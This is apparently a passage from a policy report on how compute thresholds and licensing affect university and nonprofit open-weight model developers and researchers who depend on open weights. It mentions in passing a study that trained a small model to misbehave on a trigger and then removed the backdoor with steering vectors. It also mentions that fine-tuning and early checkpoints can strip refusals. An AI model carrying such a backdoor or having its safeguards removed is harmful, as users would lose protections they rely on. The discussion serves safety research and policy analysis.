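Apertus, released in 2025, comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. Marin began at Stanford and is now a project of the nonprofit Open Athena. The newest is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

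| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 | 63% | 6.3% |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46 | 46% | 4.6% |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25 | 25% | 2.5% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24 | 24% | 2.4% |
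| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The MBZUAI figures come from *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model built on K2-Horizon. The Marin figures come from Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), and Olmo's token count comes from *Olmo 3* (2025). The estimates leave out post-training and, for Olmo 3, the later stages of pretraining, so the true totals are a little higher.

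Apertus was still the largest training run in this group in 2026, as it had been in 2025, because newer projects have moved to models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token. MBZUAI's previous flagship, the subject of *K2-V2* (2025), had 70 billion parameters. Its successor has 375 billion but uses only 24 billion for each token. Laboratories also get better results from the same amount of computation. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that Snowball's base model used a tenth of the computation of the older Marin 32B and beat it on the tests used at Marin 32B's launch.

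All six models exceed the EU's first threshold, but none reaches its second. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, whose middle tier began at 10^24, would have required every developer in the table to register a training plan and test a model monthly.

MBZUAI used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens to pretrain K2-Horizon. Generating them would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the models used 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter. Including that computation would raise the 32B model's total to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic data that is kept private, but MBZUAI may be able to leave it out because it published its pretraining data.

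### When a laboratory could reach 10^26

A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is already affordable. On B200 chips at $3.68 an hour each, such a run costs about $11 million, slightly less than the $12 million that Apertus's training would have cost on rented H100s. Apertus's original 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the threshold if the Swiss team trained it on another 8.8 trillion tokens.

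For 10^26, the answer depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. The cost of such a run fell from about $460 million on H100s in late 2023 to $114 million on B200s in late 2026 at the SemiAnalysis index price, which works out to a halving every 18 months. Ornn's September price for the B200 gives a cost of $208 million and a halving every 31 months. Extending both trends gives these rough dates:

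| Budget for one run | If $114 million halves every 18 months | If $208 million halves every 31 months |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million (Apertus's computing at market price) | 2031 | 2037 |
| $40 million | 2029 | 2033 |
| $100 million | 2027 | 2029 |

Neither trend is reliable, since H100 rents rose for much of 2026. Budgets could also grow. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia have pledged $152 million over five years to OMAI, an Ai2-led programme to build open scientific models. Jon Peddie Research puts the foundation's share at $75 million and Nvidia's at $77 million in funding and infrastructure. Ai2 says the computing is now running. A single run of 10^26 operations would cost three quarters of the total at the lower B200 price, and a programme meant to produce a range of models is unlikely to spend that much on one.

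Getting enough chips is as big an obstacle as the price. Marin trained its 535-billion-parameter model in about 80 days on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. It would have needed roughly 31,000 of them to perform 10^26 operations in the same time at the same efficiency. A public cluster with 10,000 chips of the H100's speed could do the work in about 290 days, but only if its managers turned away every other scientist. The same cluster could perform 10^25 operations in a month.

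It therefore seems reasonable to guess that the first noncommercial model above the American threshold will appear in the early 2030s, though one very large donation could bring that forward by several years.

### The work behind compliance

A laboratory that passes one of the higher thresholds takes on several separate jobs:

| Task | When the work arises | Does it grow with the number of models? |
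|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Before the first covered release, then at each update | Hardly |
| Evaluations | For each covered model | Yes |
| Outside audit | Every year, for large developers in Illinois from 2028 | Hardly |
| Security of weights | From training until publication | A little |
| Incident reporting | For as long as people use the model | Depends on use |
| Legal advice | Before training and again before release | A little |

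Not every law requires all of these, and outside audits have been the most contested. CSIS reports that New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition, while a pending Michigan bill still includes it.

The computing for evaluations can be cheap, as it was for O'Brien and colleagues' $24 fine-tuning attack and the $1,000 attacks on Firefox. People who can design such tests and tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one are harder to find. A university may have such people in its biology or security departments, but they have other jobs.

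Requirements to secure model weights are hard to apply to laboratories that work in public. Marin documents its whole training run as it happens, and anyone can follow it on a live dashboard. This doesn't expose the weights, but the laboratory would have to separate the people who can suggest code changes from those who can copy the model. MBZUAI published 380 intermediate checkpoints, or saved versions of its models from different points in training. If a laboratory did this for a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it could probably publish a checkpoint saved at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP without a report under California law, but would need a report for the first checkpoint above the threshold. It would then have to decide which later checkpoints were different enough to need their own reports.

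Developers can report only the incidents they hear about. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year (Ibrahim, 2026, *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*), but its developers only started to get direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, through a partnership with the Swiss company Proton (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). For most of that first year, a serious accident could have happened without the team finding out.

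### Fixed costs on a team of ten

There are few published estimates of what these requirements would cost a noncommercial laboratory. The best evidence is what the laboratories report about their own staff and budgets.

When Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, one person kept the run going on most days (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025). The project has since grown from one full-time employee to ten, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). Hall, a co-founder, missed the preparations for the 2026 run because of a holiday and then several weeks of illness. The team coped well, and its systems recover from hardware failures so reliably that it has not set up pagers for on-call staff. A legal duty to report incidents within 72 hours would require more formal cover, because an incident could happen while the only person who knows the rules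 is away.

If the duties above a threshold took two full-time people, one for tests and security and the other for documents, reports and work with lawyers, they would occupy a fifth of Marin's present staff but only 0.04% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees. Marin could not have met these duties at all in 2025.

The same holds for money. *Olmo 3* puts the model's computing bill at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. If the two employees cost $250,000 each, they would add 18 percent to that bill in a single year. They would add less than half a percent to the $139 million cost of a 10^26 run at the same hourly price. (Olmo's bill is also a reminder that the formula for training compute gives a minimum. It covers about 1.4 million chip-hours, nearly twice what the formula and the usual chip speed imply for the initial pretraining, and Ai2 attributes a substantial share of its post-training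 computing to evaluating checkpoints.)

A company can recover such costs from customers, but a laboratory that gives its models away has to raise the money from funders, who often restrict how it is spent. Donated computing is even less flexible. A laboratory with $5 million worth of chip time may still be unable to pay a lawyer, because it can't exchange the chip time for cash.

Some duties would also outlast the funding. OMAI runs for five years, but copies of its models will circulate for much longer. Someone would also have to maintain a safety plan after the people who wrote it leave. GeekWire reported in 2026 that Ai2's chief executive and chief operating officer were both leaving, although existing commitments, including OMAI, would continue.

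### Apertus under the EU's rules

Apertus is the best example of a university project that planned for regulation. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, call it the first academic model of its kind at 70 billion parameters. In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" and listed three measures: respecting website owners' opt-outs, removing personal data from the training text, and taking steps to stop the model from memorising passages.

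The first of these is part of the copyright policy the Act requires. Preventing memorisation also helps with copyright, since a model that can't reproduce an article is less likely to infringe the rights in it. Removing personal data matters more for privacy law.

All three measures apply before or during training, which suits an open-weight developer. Part of their burden is the loss of training text, which is harder to see than legal fees. Ibrahim reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit Apertus's competitiveness, but it is unclear whether the missing text contributes to this.

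By November, the project's new website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, listed the same measures under the heading "Responsible at Scale" instead of the earlier "Compliant at Scale", and omitted the earlier reference to the AI Act. The developers did not explain the change. The new wording is sensible because a developer can describe what it did to its data, but only regulators and courts can decide whether that was enough.

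Apertus's Swiss developers would have trouble relying on the Act's research exclusion if they needed it. They have released several versions, including 16 small models in June 2026. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner, and Proton offers Apertus 1.5 in its commercial assistant, Lumo. A regulator could reasonably see this as regular supply to the market. The developers can rely more safely on the open-source exemption, which also spares them and MBZUAI from appointing an EU representative.

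### Who the developer is

Most of the rules assume that one organisation trains a model, but noncommercial projects often involve several. Coles and colleagues, who wrote an account of training Apertus, work at CSCS, Nvidia, the computer maker HPE, EPFL and ETH Zurich. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, also thanks teams from Hugging Face and Swisscom. Under the EU's guidelines, the project's coordinator would normally be responsible, but an initiative with two universities and a computing centre at its core may not have an obvious coordinator.

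*Jais 2* (2026) lists a university, MBZUAI, and two companies, Cerebras Systems and Inception, as developers of the Arabic model it describes. If a similar group trained a frontier model in New York, a corporate partner with $600 million in revenue would have the full duties of a large developer, while its university partner might have none because the state exempts academic research.

The state laws might also fail to cover a consortium. If three universities each contributed 4 × 10^25 operations on their own clusters, the finished model, at 1.2 × 10^26, would be a frontier model. But on the narrow reading of California's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, and each university could argue that it had not. The state would reply that they acted together. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by requiring joint projects to name one responsible body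 before training starts.

Student and volunteer contributors also raise the question of who would bear the duties. On its Hugging Face page, Marin invites anyone who shares its aims to contribute. Someone who suggests a better optimiser has not trained the model in any ordinary sense, so the duties would fall on Open Athena. If a volunteer project had no organisation behind it, the law could be enforced only against individuals.

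Contributors may also lack protection when they report a danger. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in New York's. Protections written for employees might not cover a doctoral student on a stipend, who could be the first to see an alarming test result but depends on the project's leader for a degree.

Moving a project out of a university can reduce or increase its legal duties, depending on the state. Marin began at Stanford in 2024, but Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the nonprofit now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. If the project had trained a frontier model at Stanford, the university's revenue would have made it a large developer under California law. Open Athena would probably be in the lower tier unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. The same move from Columbia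 would have had the opposite effect in New York, because the project would have left an exempt university for a nonprofit without an exemption.

California counts affiliates' revenue, which creates a related problem for commercial spin-outs. A start-up with no sales could count as a large frontier developer if the university whose professors founded it kept control. If the university held only a small minority stake, it normally wouldn't control the company, and only the start-up's own revenue would count. FRONTIER's spending test would avoid most of these odd results.

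### Donated chips

Spending tests may not count donations, however. The Huang Foundation, set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, paid for Marin's largest run, and Google had donated the computing for earlier ones. The 80 days of training were worth about $5.4 million at the B200 price. S.B. 1047 would have valued computing at average cloud prices regardless of who paid for it. FRONTIER counts AI spending, so a laboratory could argue that using a gift isn't spending. If that argument held, a laboratory with a large enough donation could train a frontier model and stay in the lowest tier.

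Donated chips also come with deadlines. Dial writes that Marin received its chips on 15 July and had to produce the best model it could by December. The plan allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. A duty to publish a report would have had little effect on this schedule, but a licensing requirement might have disrupted it. If the team had needed a training permit and could not apply until it knew which chips it would get, a 60-day review would have used up the reserve and more than half of the training time. Leaving 768 chips idle for that long would waste about $4.1 million of computing. A company with its own chips could use them for other work and start the run later, but a laboratory with donated chips might lose them.

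A regulator could reduce this risk by approving a planned run before the laboratory has secured its chips. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have made this difficult, because each hardware permit covered one particular collection of chips.

### Whether noncommercial developers should be exempt

Supporters of an exemption can point to what these laboratories give other researchers. With K2-Horizon, MBZUAI published 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories along with the weights. Four of the models were trained on the same data, so scientists can study how a model's size affects its behaviour while the data stays constant. No leading company offers anything comparable for its best models. Ai2 argues that the computing used to train an open model remains valuable after training ends, because others can reuse the data, checkpoints and methods. Open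 Athena expects that, without models outsiders can inspect, the study of AI will "take a back seat to private research and development".

These laboratories also mostly trail the frontier. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, so publishing it adds little to what an attacker can already download. Fixed costs also take up more of a small budget, so a rule that would only inconvenience a company could stop a university from working on large models. That research would then be left to the companies the rule was meant to regulate.

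The objection to exempting universities and nonprofits is that a model's weights are as dangerous when a university publishes them as when a company does. OpenAI, now a frontier developer, began as a nonprofit. An exemption based on tax status would also encourage companies to use nonprofits as a front. A company could donate chips and staff to a friendly laboratory, which could then release a model that the company would have had to test. A law could limit this by denying the exemption to projects that depend on one corporate donor, but that would also exclude some genuine research, because few donors other than technology companies have enough computing power to give.

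K2-Horizon, MBZUAI's 375-billion-parameter model, is a real example of the objection. In MBZUAI's comparison with four open-weight models released around the same time, it came first or second on most of the coding and agentic tests. One of the four was GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model in June. Coding and hacking skills overlap enough that a university model at this level should be tested for hacking, even though coding tests don't measure hacking and stronger open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have appeared since. K2-Horizon was weaker in expert-level science, so help with biological weapons is a less immediate worry.

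Its training took about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which the American rules begin. MBZUAI's 36-billion-parameter model nearly matches its 32-billion-parameter one while using a seventh as many parameters for each token, so the computation needed for a given ability is still falling. A noncommercial model could therefore become dangerous long before the rules require its developer to have a safety plan. Exempting noncommercial laboratories from these rules would not change that, since none is near the threshold. An exemption would matter much more under a rule based on capabilities.

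Full openness also adds a smaller risk. Checkpoints from every stage of training include some from before the model was trained to refuse requests, so a user doesn't have to remove the safeguards. Removing them takes so little effort that this probably makes little difference to a competent attacker.

Universities and nonprofit laboratories have a much stronger case for exemption from paperwork than from testing. A fully open laboratory already publishes more about its data and methods than the transparency rules require, and an annual audit of a ten-person team would reveal little. Testing is still needed to find out whether a model can break into a network, because the published information doesn't show this.

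Donors and public computing centres could spare the laboratory the cost of testing by reserving part of each grant for tests before publication. One percent of Marin's chip time would have been about 15,000 chip-hours, worth about $54,000. Universities could get the expertise from government institutes. If a university's model came close to the best open models, CAISI and Britain's AISI could test it before release, as they did with Kimi K3.

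## How licensing affects researchers who train no frontier model

Most academics who study language models work on models that someone else trained, so a rule can hurt them even if it places no duties on them, as Fei-Fei Li argued about S.B. 1047. If companies published fewer weights, the harm to these researchers would depend on what they need the weights for and whether they could use something else instead.

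### What researchers do with weights

A researcher using a provider's interface can usually do little more than send a model text and read its answer. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compares 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used open models in ways that required the weights with 137 papers that used closed models. In the 129 closed-model papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, the researchers worked by prompting. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model.

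Of the open-model papers, 67 percent needed weights for fine-tuning, the most common reason. Users of OpenAI's fine-tuning interface could upload a training file of up to 512 megabytes and change a handful of settings, but they couldn't try a new training method or see what had changed inside the model.

Another 27 percent of the papers examined a model's internal computation, and some of these also involved fine-tuning. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher with the weights can record activations, set some to zero, or copy them from one prompt into another. If copying a few activations changes the second prompt's answer to the first's, they probably carry the relevant information.

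Researchers also test safeguards by working with a model's internals. One team in Singapore identified several layers that mattered for safety and edited them, which made the models' refusals harder to bypass. Another team used a model's internals to design image alterations that controlled the model's output more than 80 percent of the time. Outsiders can test refusals by prompting alone, but they need the weights to learn how easily someone could train the refusals away.

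Weights also allow exact replication, because a downloaded file stays the same after its developer stops offering the model. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) checked 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34 percent relied on at least one model that the provider had shut down. Nobody can rerun those experiments in full through an official interface, although their conclusions may still be right.

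### How much published work relies on open models

Dong and colleagues used a language model to extract the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. In a manual check of 100 papers, the extraction was about 95 percent accurate. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6 percent used at least one open-weight language model and 47.8 percent used a closed one, so some used both.

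*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers across science that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. In 2026, open-weight models appeared in 87.2 percent of the papers that used several model families and 44.0 percent of those that used only one. The lower figure is a better guide to dependence on open-weight models, because researchers who compare many models tend to include a few open ones anyway.

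*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of half a million papers, found that 78 percent of the models scientists adopted from 2019 were open. Most of that use involved vision models, and nearly three quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. No serious licensing proposal would cover most of these models.

All three studies count use, which overstates need. Someone who only prompts a downloaded model could often have prompted a closed one instead.

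### Whether a licence would reach these models

The open language models in Dong and colleagues' sample were mostly small, with a median of 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. That is also below the 10^24 FLOP at which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have required registration. A licence requirement starting at 10^26 FLOP would therefore not affect most current academic work, unless companies stopped publishing models in response.

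Researchers who study abilities that only the strongest models have are most at risk. This group is smaller, but its work is often the most relevant to the dangers licensing is meant to address.

The effect also depends on which country restricts releases. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that among 2026 papers that used a single model family and had no observed link to China, 9.2 percent used a Chinese open model and 18.5 percent used another open model. American restrictions on publishing weights would therefore affect these researchers more than Chinese restrictions would, though many could switch to Alibaba's Qwen, already the most popular open family. For papers from Chinese institutions, the figures are 37.1 and 15.0 percent, so Chinese restrictions would affect those researchers more.

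### What the substitutes can replace

If companies published fewer weights, researchers would have three main alternatives. A provider could offer an interface with deeper access, promise not to punish independent testers, or publish an analog model, which is a small relative of its closed model.

| Research | Deeper interface | Safe harbour for testers | Analog model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining internal computation | Possible in principle, but exposes the most | No | Yes, on the small model |
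| Fine-tuning experiments | Yes, within the provider's limits | No | Yes, on the small model |
| Exact replication | Only while the provider keeps that version running | No | Yes, for results on the small model |
| Testing the deployed model's safeguards | Yes | Yes, from outside | Only indirectly |

### Deeper access through the provider

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They proposed a "research API", a programming interface with more functions than the commercial one. It would keep old model versions available, show the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, allow flexible fine-tuning, and offer related models of different sizes. Trusted researchers would get more sensitive access and more information about how the company trained the model.

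Access through an interface would serve evaluation well, since evaluators mostly need to send a model many prompts. Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, is much harder to support this way. One interviewee said that "you'd need everything". Others thought researchers could run some experiments on a model's internals without seeing the numbers themselves, although even that might reveal the model's architecture. None of the 25 interpretability papers and 19 alignment papers in the review relied on an interface alone. The alignment papers often involve fine-tuning.

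Companies have adopted parts of the idea, such as limited fine-tuning and research credits. The closest thing to a general commitment is in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories promise to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any available record of the model's step-by-step reasoning. A company can provide this access through an interface, on its premises or by publishing the weights.

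The commitment covers only models with systemic risk and excludes those similar to a model already judged safe. It is meant for finding dangers, so a linguist studying grammar could not use it to claim access. It also doesn't promise access to activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside evaluators usually get too little access, information and time, and proposes more specific levels of access for the code.

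Licensing itself can also interrupt access through a provider. During the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a laboratory running an experiment on Fable would have had to stop for 18 days, while one using downloaded weights could have continued.

### Protection for independent testers

Many companies' terms of service prohibit things safety testers have to do, such as trying to get round a model's refusals. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. They proposed that companies commit to two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, it would not close their accounts, or would at least offer an independent appeal.

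A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of using the access researchers already have, but doesn't give them deeper access. It also covers only civil claims by the company that offers it. A researcher who got an image generator to produce illegal material could still be prosecuted, and only a government could remove that risk.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) still described independent evaluation as lacking legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that its customers can adopt. Anthropic is a customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the terms.

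The EU code protects independent evaluators more than most company policies do. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against the independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow a disclosure policy. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. California's S.B. 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it gives outside testers no comparable protection.

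### Small models trained like large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose legally requiring laboratories to release a small analog of each frontier model within one to three months of deploying it. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters as the frontier model. The laboratory would train it on the same data and then distil the large model into it. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, the analog would have 15 billion to 150 billion, which is larger than most models academics use now.

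The proposal depends on whether findings carry over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to misbehave whenever its input contained a trigger. They then took a vector that stopped this and adapted it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the misbehaviour from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent.

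That is encouraging, but a model with 3 billion parameters is a thousandth the size of the largest open ones. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may appear only at the frontier. For example, one researcher told Bucknall and Trager in an interview that GPT-4 could easily keep track of words that a user had replaced with x and y, while a large open model of the time struggled. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a repair worked on the closed model, because only the laboratory could apply it.

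The proposal's estimate of $92,759 for an 8-billion-parameter analog looks too low. It assumes 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training, enough for about 170 billion tokens at the speed assumed earlier. If the frontier model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the analog had to use the same data, training would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million at $2.82 an hour. That is still less than 1 percent of the cost of a 10^26-operation training run, so the expense is a weak objection.

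No law described here requires analog models, and no frontier laboratory is known to have adopted the policy. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are the closest existing releases, but neither company has shown that it trained them on the same data as its best closed models. Researchers don't widely use them as stand-ins either. In 2026, Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of Dunivin's single-family papers and gpt-oss in 0.7 percent.

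### Public computing

Researchers also need chips to run the models they download. The main public programme for this in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Other agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and credits for closed models. By early estimates, the pilot's capacity was about 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second, or roughly that of 3,800 H100 chips at their rated speed.

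A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, enough for about thirteen training runs of 10^26 operations if the money were spent on nothing else. The pilot has received far less. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to coordinate the programme, which would pay for less than a fifth of one such run even if all of it were spent on chips.

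California's planned cluster, CalCompute, has no machines yet, but Britain and Switzerland already have large public systems:

| System | Approximate size in H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at launch | 3,800 | 76 days | 760 days |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 54 days | 540 days |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 27 days | 270 days |
| CalCompute | None yet | – | – |

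These times apply only if a system does nothing else. NAIRR could not carry out a single run of this kind, because its capacity is spread over many separate machines. Public computing could support training at the EU's upper threshold, though this would leave less capacity for other scientists, but it could not realistically support training at the American threshold.

Studying a finished model costs much less than training one. Running a 3-trillion-parameter model takes about 40 H100s, which cost roughly $19,000 a week. NAIRR could support many such projects, but only on models with published weights, because academics can't study the internals of a closed model however many chips they have.

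### The case for controlled access

Supporters of controlled access think it can give researchers most of what they need without also giving criminals the weights. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents structured access as a compromise between publishing a model and withholding it entirely. Özcan and colleagues would still allow open release, but only when there is credible evidence that a model's developers can manage the risks.

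Current research practice gives this view considerable support. Most evaluations require only prompting a model, and the interpretability researchers interviewed in 2023 thought their methods were too immature for the largest models. If licensing withheld only the few most dangerous models, academics could develop their methods on smaller open models and then apply for access to use them on frontier models.

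The weakness of company access programmes is that the company decides who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to get into its programme, and that some applicants never heard back. A company also has little reason to admit someone who may embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or NAIRR approve researchers instead, as the University of Michigan did for a study of Meta's user data. Deep access is also a security risk, because each outsider who has it is another possible route for theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared standards for different levels of access so that security concerns don't block important tests.

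Controlled access is a reasonable substitute for open weights when researchers evaluate the most dangerous models, but a poor one when they replicate results or study a model's internals. A licensing law could improve controlled access by making it a condition of the permit. If a regulator refused to let a company publish a model's weights, the company would have to give access to researchers chosen by an independent body and keep each version available for several years. None of the American bills is reported to include such a condition.

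## One release under company, model and compute licensing

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on donated chips and publishes the weights. (A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token would reach that figure after training on 40 trillion tokens.) At $2.82 per H100-hour, the compute is worth about $235 million, nearly six times the laboratory's annual revenue. A university then fine-tunes the model with 10^22 FLOP, worth about $20,000, to make a better programming tutor, and accidentally makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company hosts the university's version, and a customer uses it to break into a bank's computer systems.

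Real laws often combine triggers, as S.B. 53 does, so it is easier to compare three simplified licences:

- A company licence makes a developer get permission before releasing any model if it has more than $500 million in revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI.
- A model licence makes anyone get permission before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- A compute licence makes anyone get permission before using more than 10^26 FLOP on one project, and data centres must check the permit.

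| | Company licence | Model licence | Compute licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | No permit | Permit before publishing | Permit before training |
| University | Permit before release if its revenue exceeds $500 million | Permit before release if the original training counts | No permit |
| Hosting company | No permit unless it is also a large developer | Permit before launch if hosting counts as release | No permit unless running the model takes more than 10^26 FLOP |
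| Customer | No permit | No permit | No permit |
| What the regulator can do after publication | Revoke the university's permit, if it needed one | Revoke permits, which removes the official download and any licensed host's copy | Withhold computing from later training runs and very large hosts |

The company licence produces the strangest result. The laboratory can publish a model that took $235 million of computing without a permit, while a large research university needs one to release a $20,000 modification. Dropping the revenue test would exempt the university, but then nobody would need a permit. Counting the donated chips as spending would make no difference, because $235 million is well below the $1 billion threshold.

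The model licence applies at the last moment when a refusal can keep the weights private. Its weak point is the university's modified version, which raises total compute only from 1.2 to 1.2001 × 10^26 FLOP. If the original training compute counts, every hobbyist who shares a modified copy needs a licence. If it doesn't, nobody reviews the version the customer used.

A regulator issuing a compute licence must decide before anyone knows what the model can do. It could require the laboratory to seek further approval before publishing, but that would add a model licence to the compute licence. A very large host might also need a compute licence. Running this model takes about 10^12 FLOP per token, so a host would pass 10^26 FLOP after processing 100 trillion tokens, a total that a small host would never reach.

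Only the hosting company could stop the attack while it is happening, by closing the customer's account or switching off the model. Yet it needs a permit only in special cases. The nonprofit and the university can't change the copy on the host's servers. If the customer had downloaded the weights and run them himself, the host couldn't have stopped him either.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows whether the original developer needs a permit when one fact changes.

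| Change | Company licence | Model licence | Compute licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rich company trains a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| The nonprofit is abroad | No | Yes, but hard to enforce | Only if the regulator controls its chips |
| Three partners each do a third of the training | Only partners above the company threshold | Yes, but the law must say who applies | No, unless the regulator adds their computing together |
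| Better methods need a tenth of the compute | No | No | No |

The rich company's small model would cost about $2 million to train. The company licence would cover it because the company is rich, even if nobody had noticed the danger, and would also cover the company's harmless models. If the nonprofit trained an identical model, none of the licences would apply. Small models can quickly catch up with larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding within months.

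If the nonprofit is abroad and has no staff or money in the country, a regulator can refuse it a permit but has little power over it. The regulator could instead require domestic companies that host the model to get a permit. That would cover the bank break-in if the customer used a domestic host, but the customer could switch to a foreign one. Chip export controls might have slowed the training, but they can't affect a finished model.

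Of the three licences, the compute licence is the easiest to evade by splitting the training. Each partner uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $78 million, so each data centre runs a job at only 40 percent of the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make customers declare joint projects and would have to count later runs that continue training the same model. A model licence avoids the problem because its threshold applies to all the computation used to produce the finished weights.

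With more efficient methods, a model with the same abilities would take only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $23.5 million, and would fall outside the model and compute licences. The company licence has no compute threshold, so it would still cover a rich developer but not the nonprofit. Lowering the thresholds of the other two licences to 10^25 would cover the new model, but also older, less efficient models that are no more dangerous than before. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder version of this problem, in which a covered model discovers the better method. A law could also cover any model built with that method, but after a few rounds of such discoveries it would be very hard to tell which models descended from which.

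### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater's principle that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control" offers a way to divide duties among everyone involved in a release. He objects to making developers of open projects monitor what everyone does with their work, but he doesn't think the projects should be exempt. One of his examples is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for some organisations that act as "open-source software stewards".

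In the bank break-in, the principle gives each party duties while that party can still do something useful. The nonprofit controls every copy of the model until it publishes, so it should test the model beforehand, including with the safeguards removed. The university knows what it trained the model on and can check whether the refusals still work. The host can look for signs of abuse and close accounts, and the customer knows what he intends to do.

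Critics could object that this leaves nobody responsible for published weights. The nonprofit never saw the university's version, the university didn't mean to weaken the refusals, and the host didn't know the customer's plans. If the police can't find the customer, the bank bears the loss. The word "actual" makes the problem worse. Read literally, the principle gives a laboratory a reason not to test its model, because without tests it has no actual knowledge of what the model can do.

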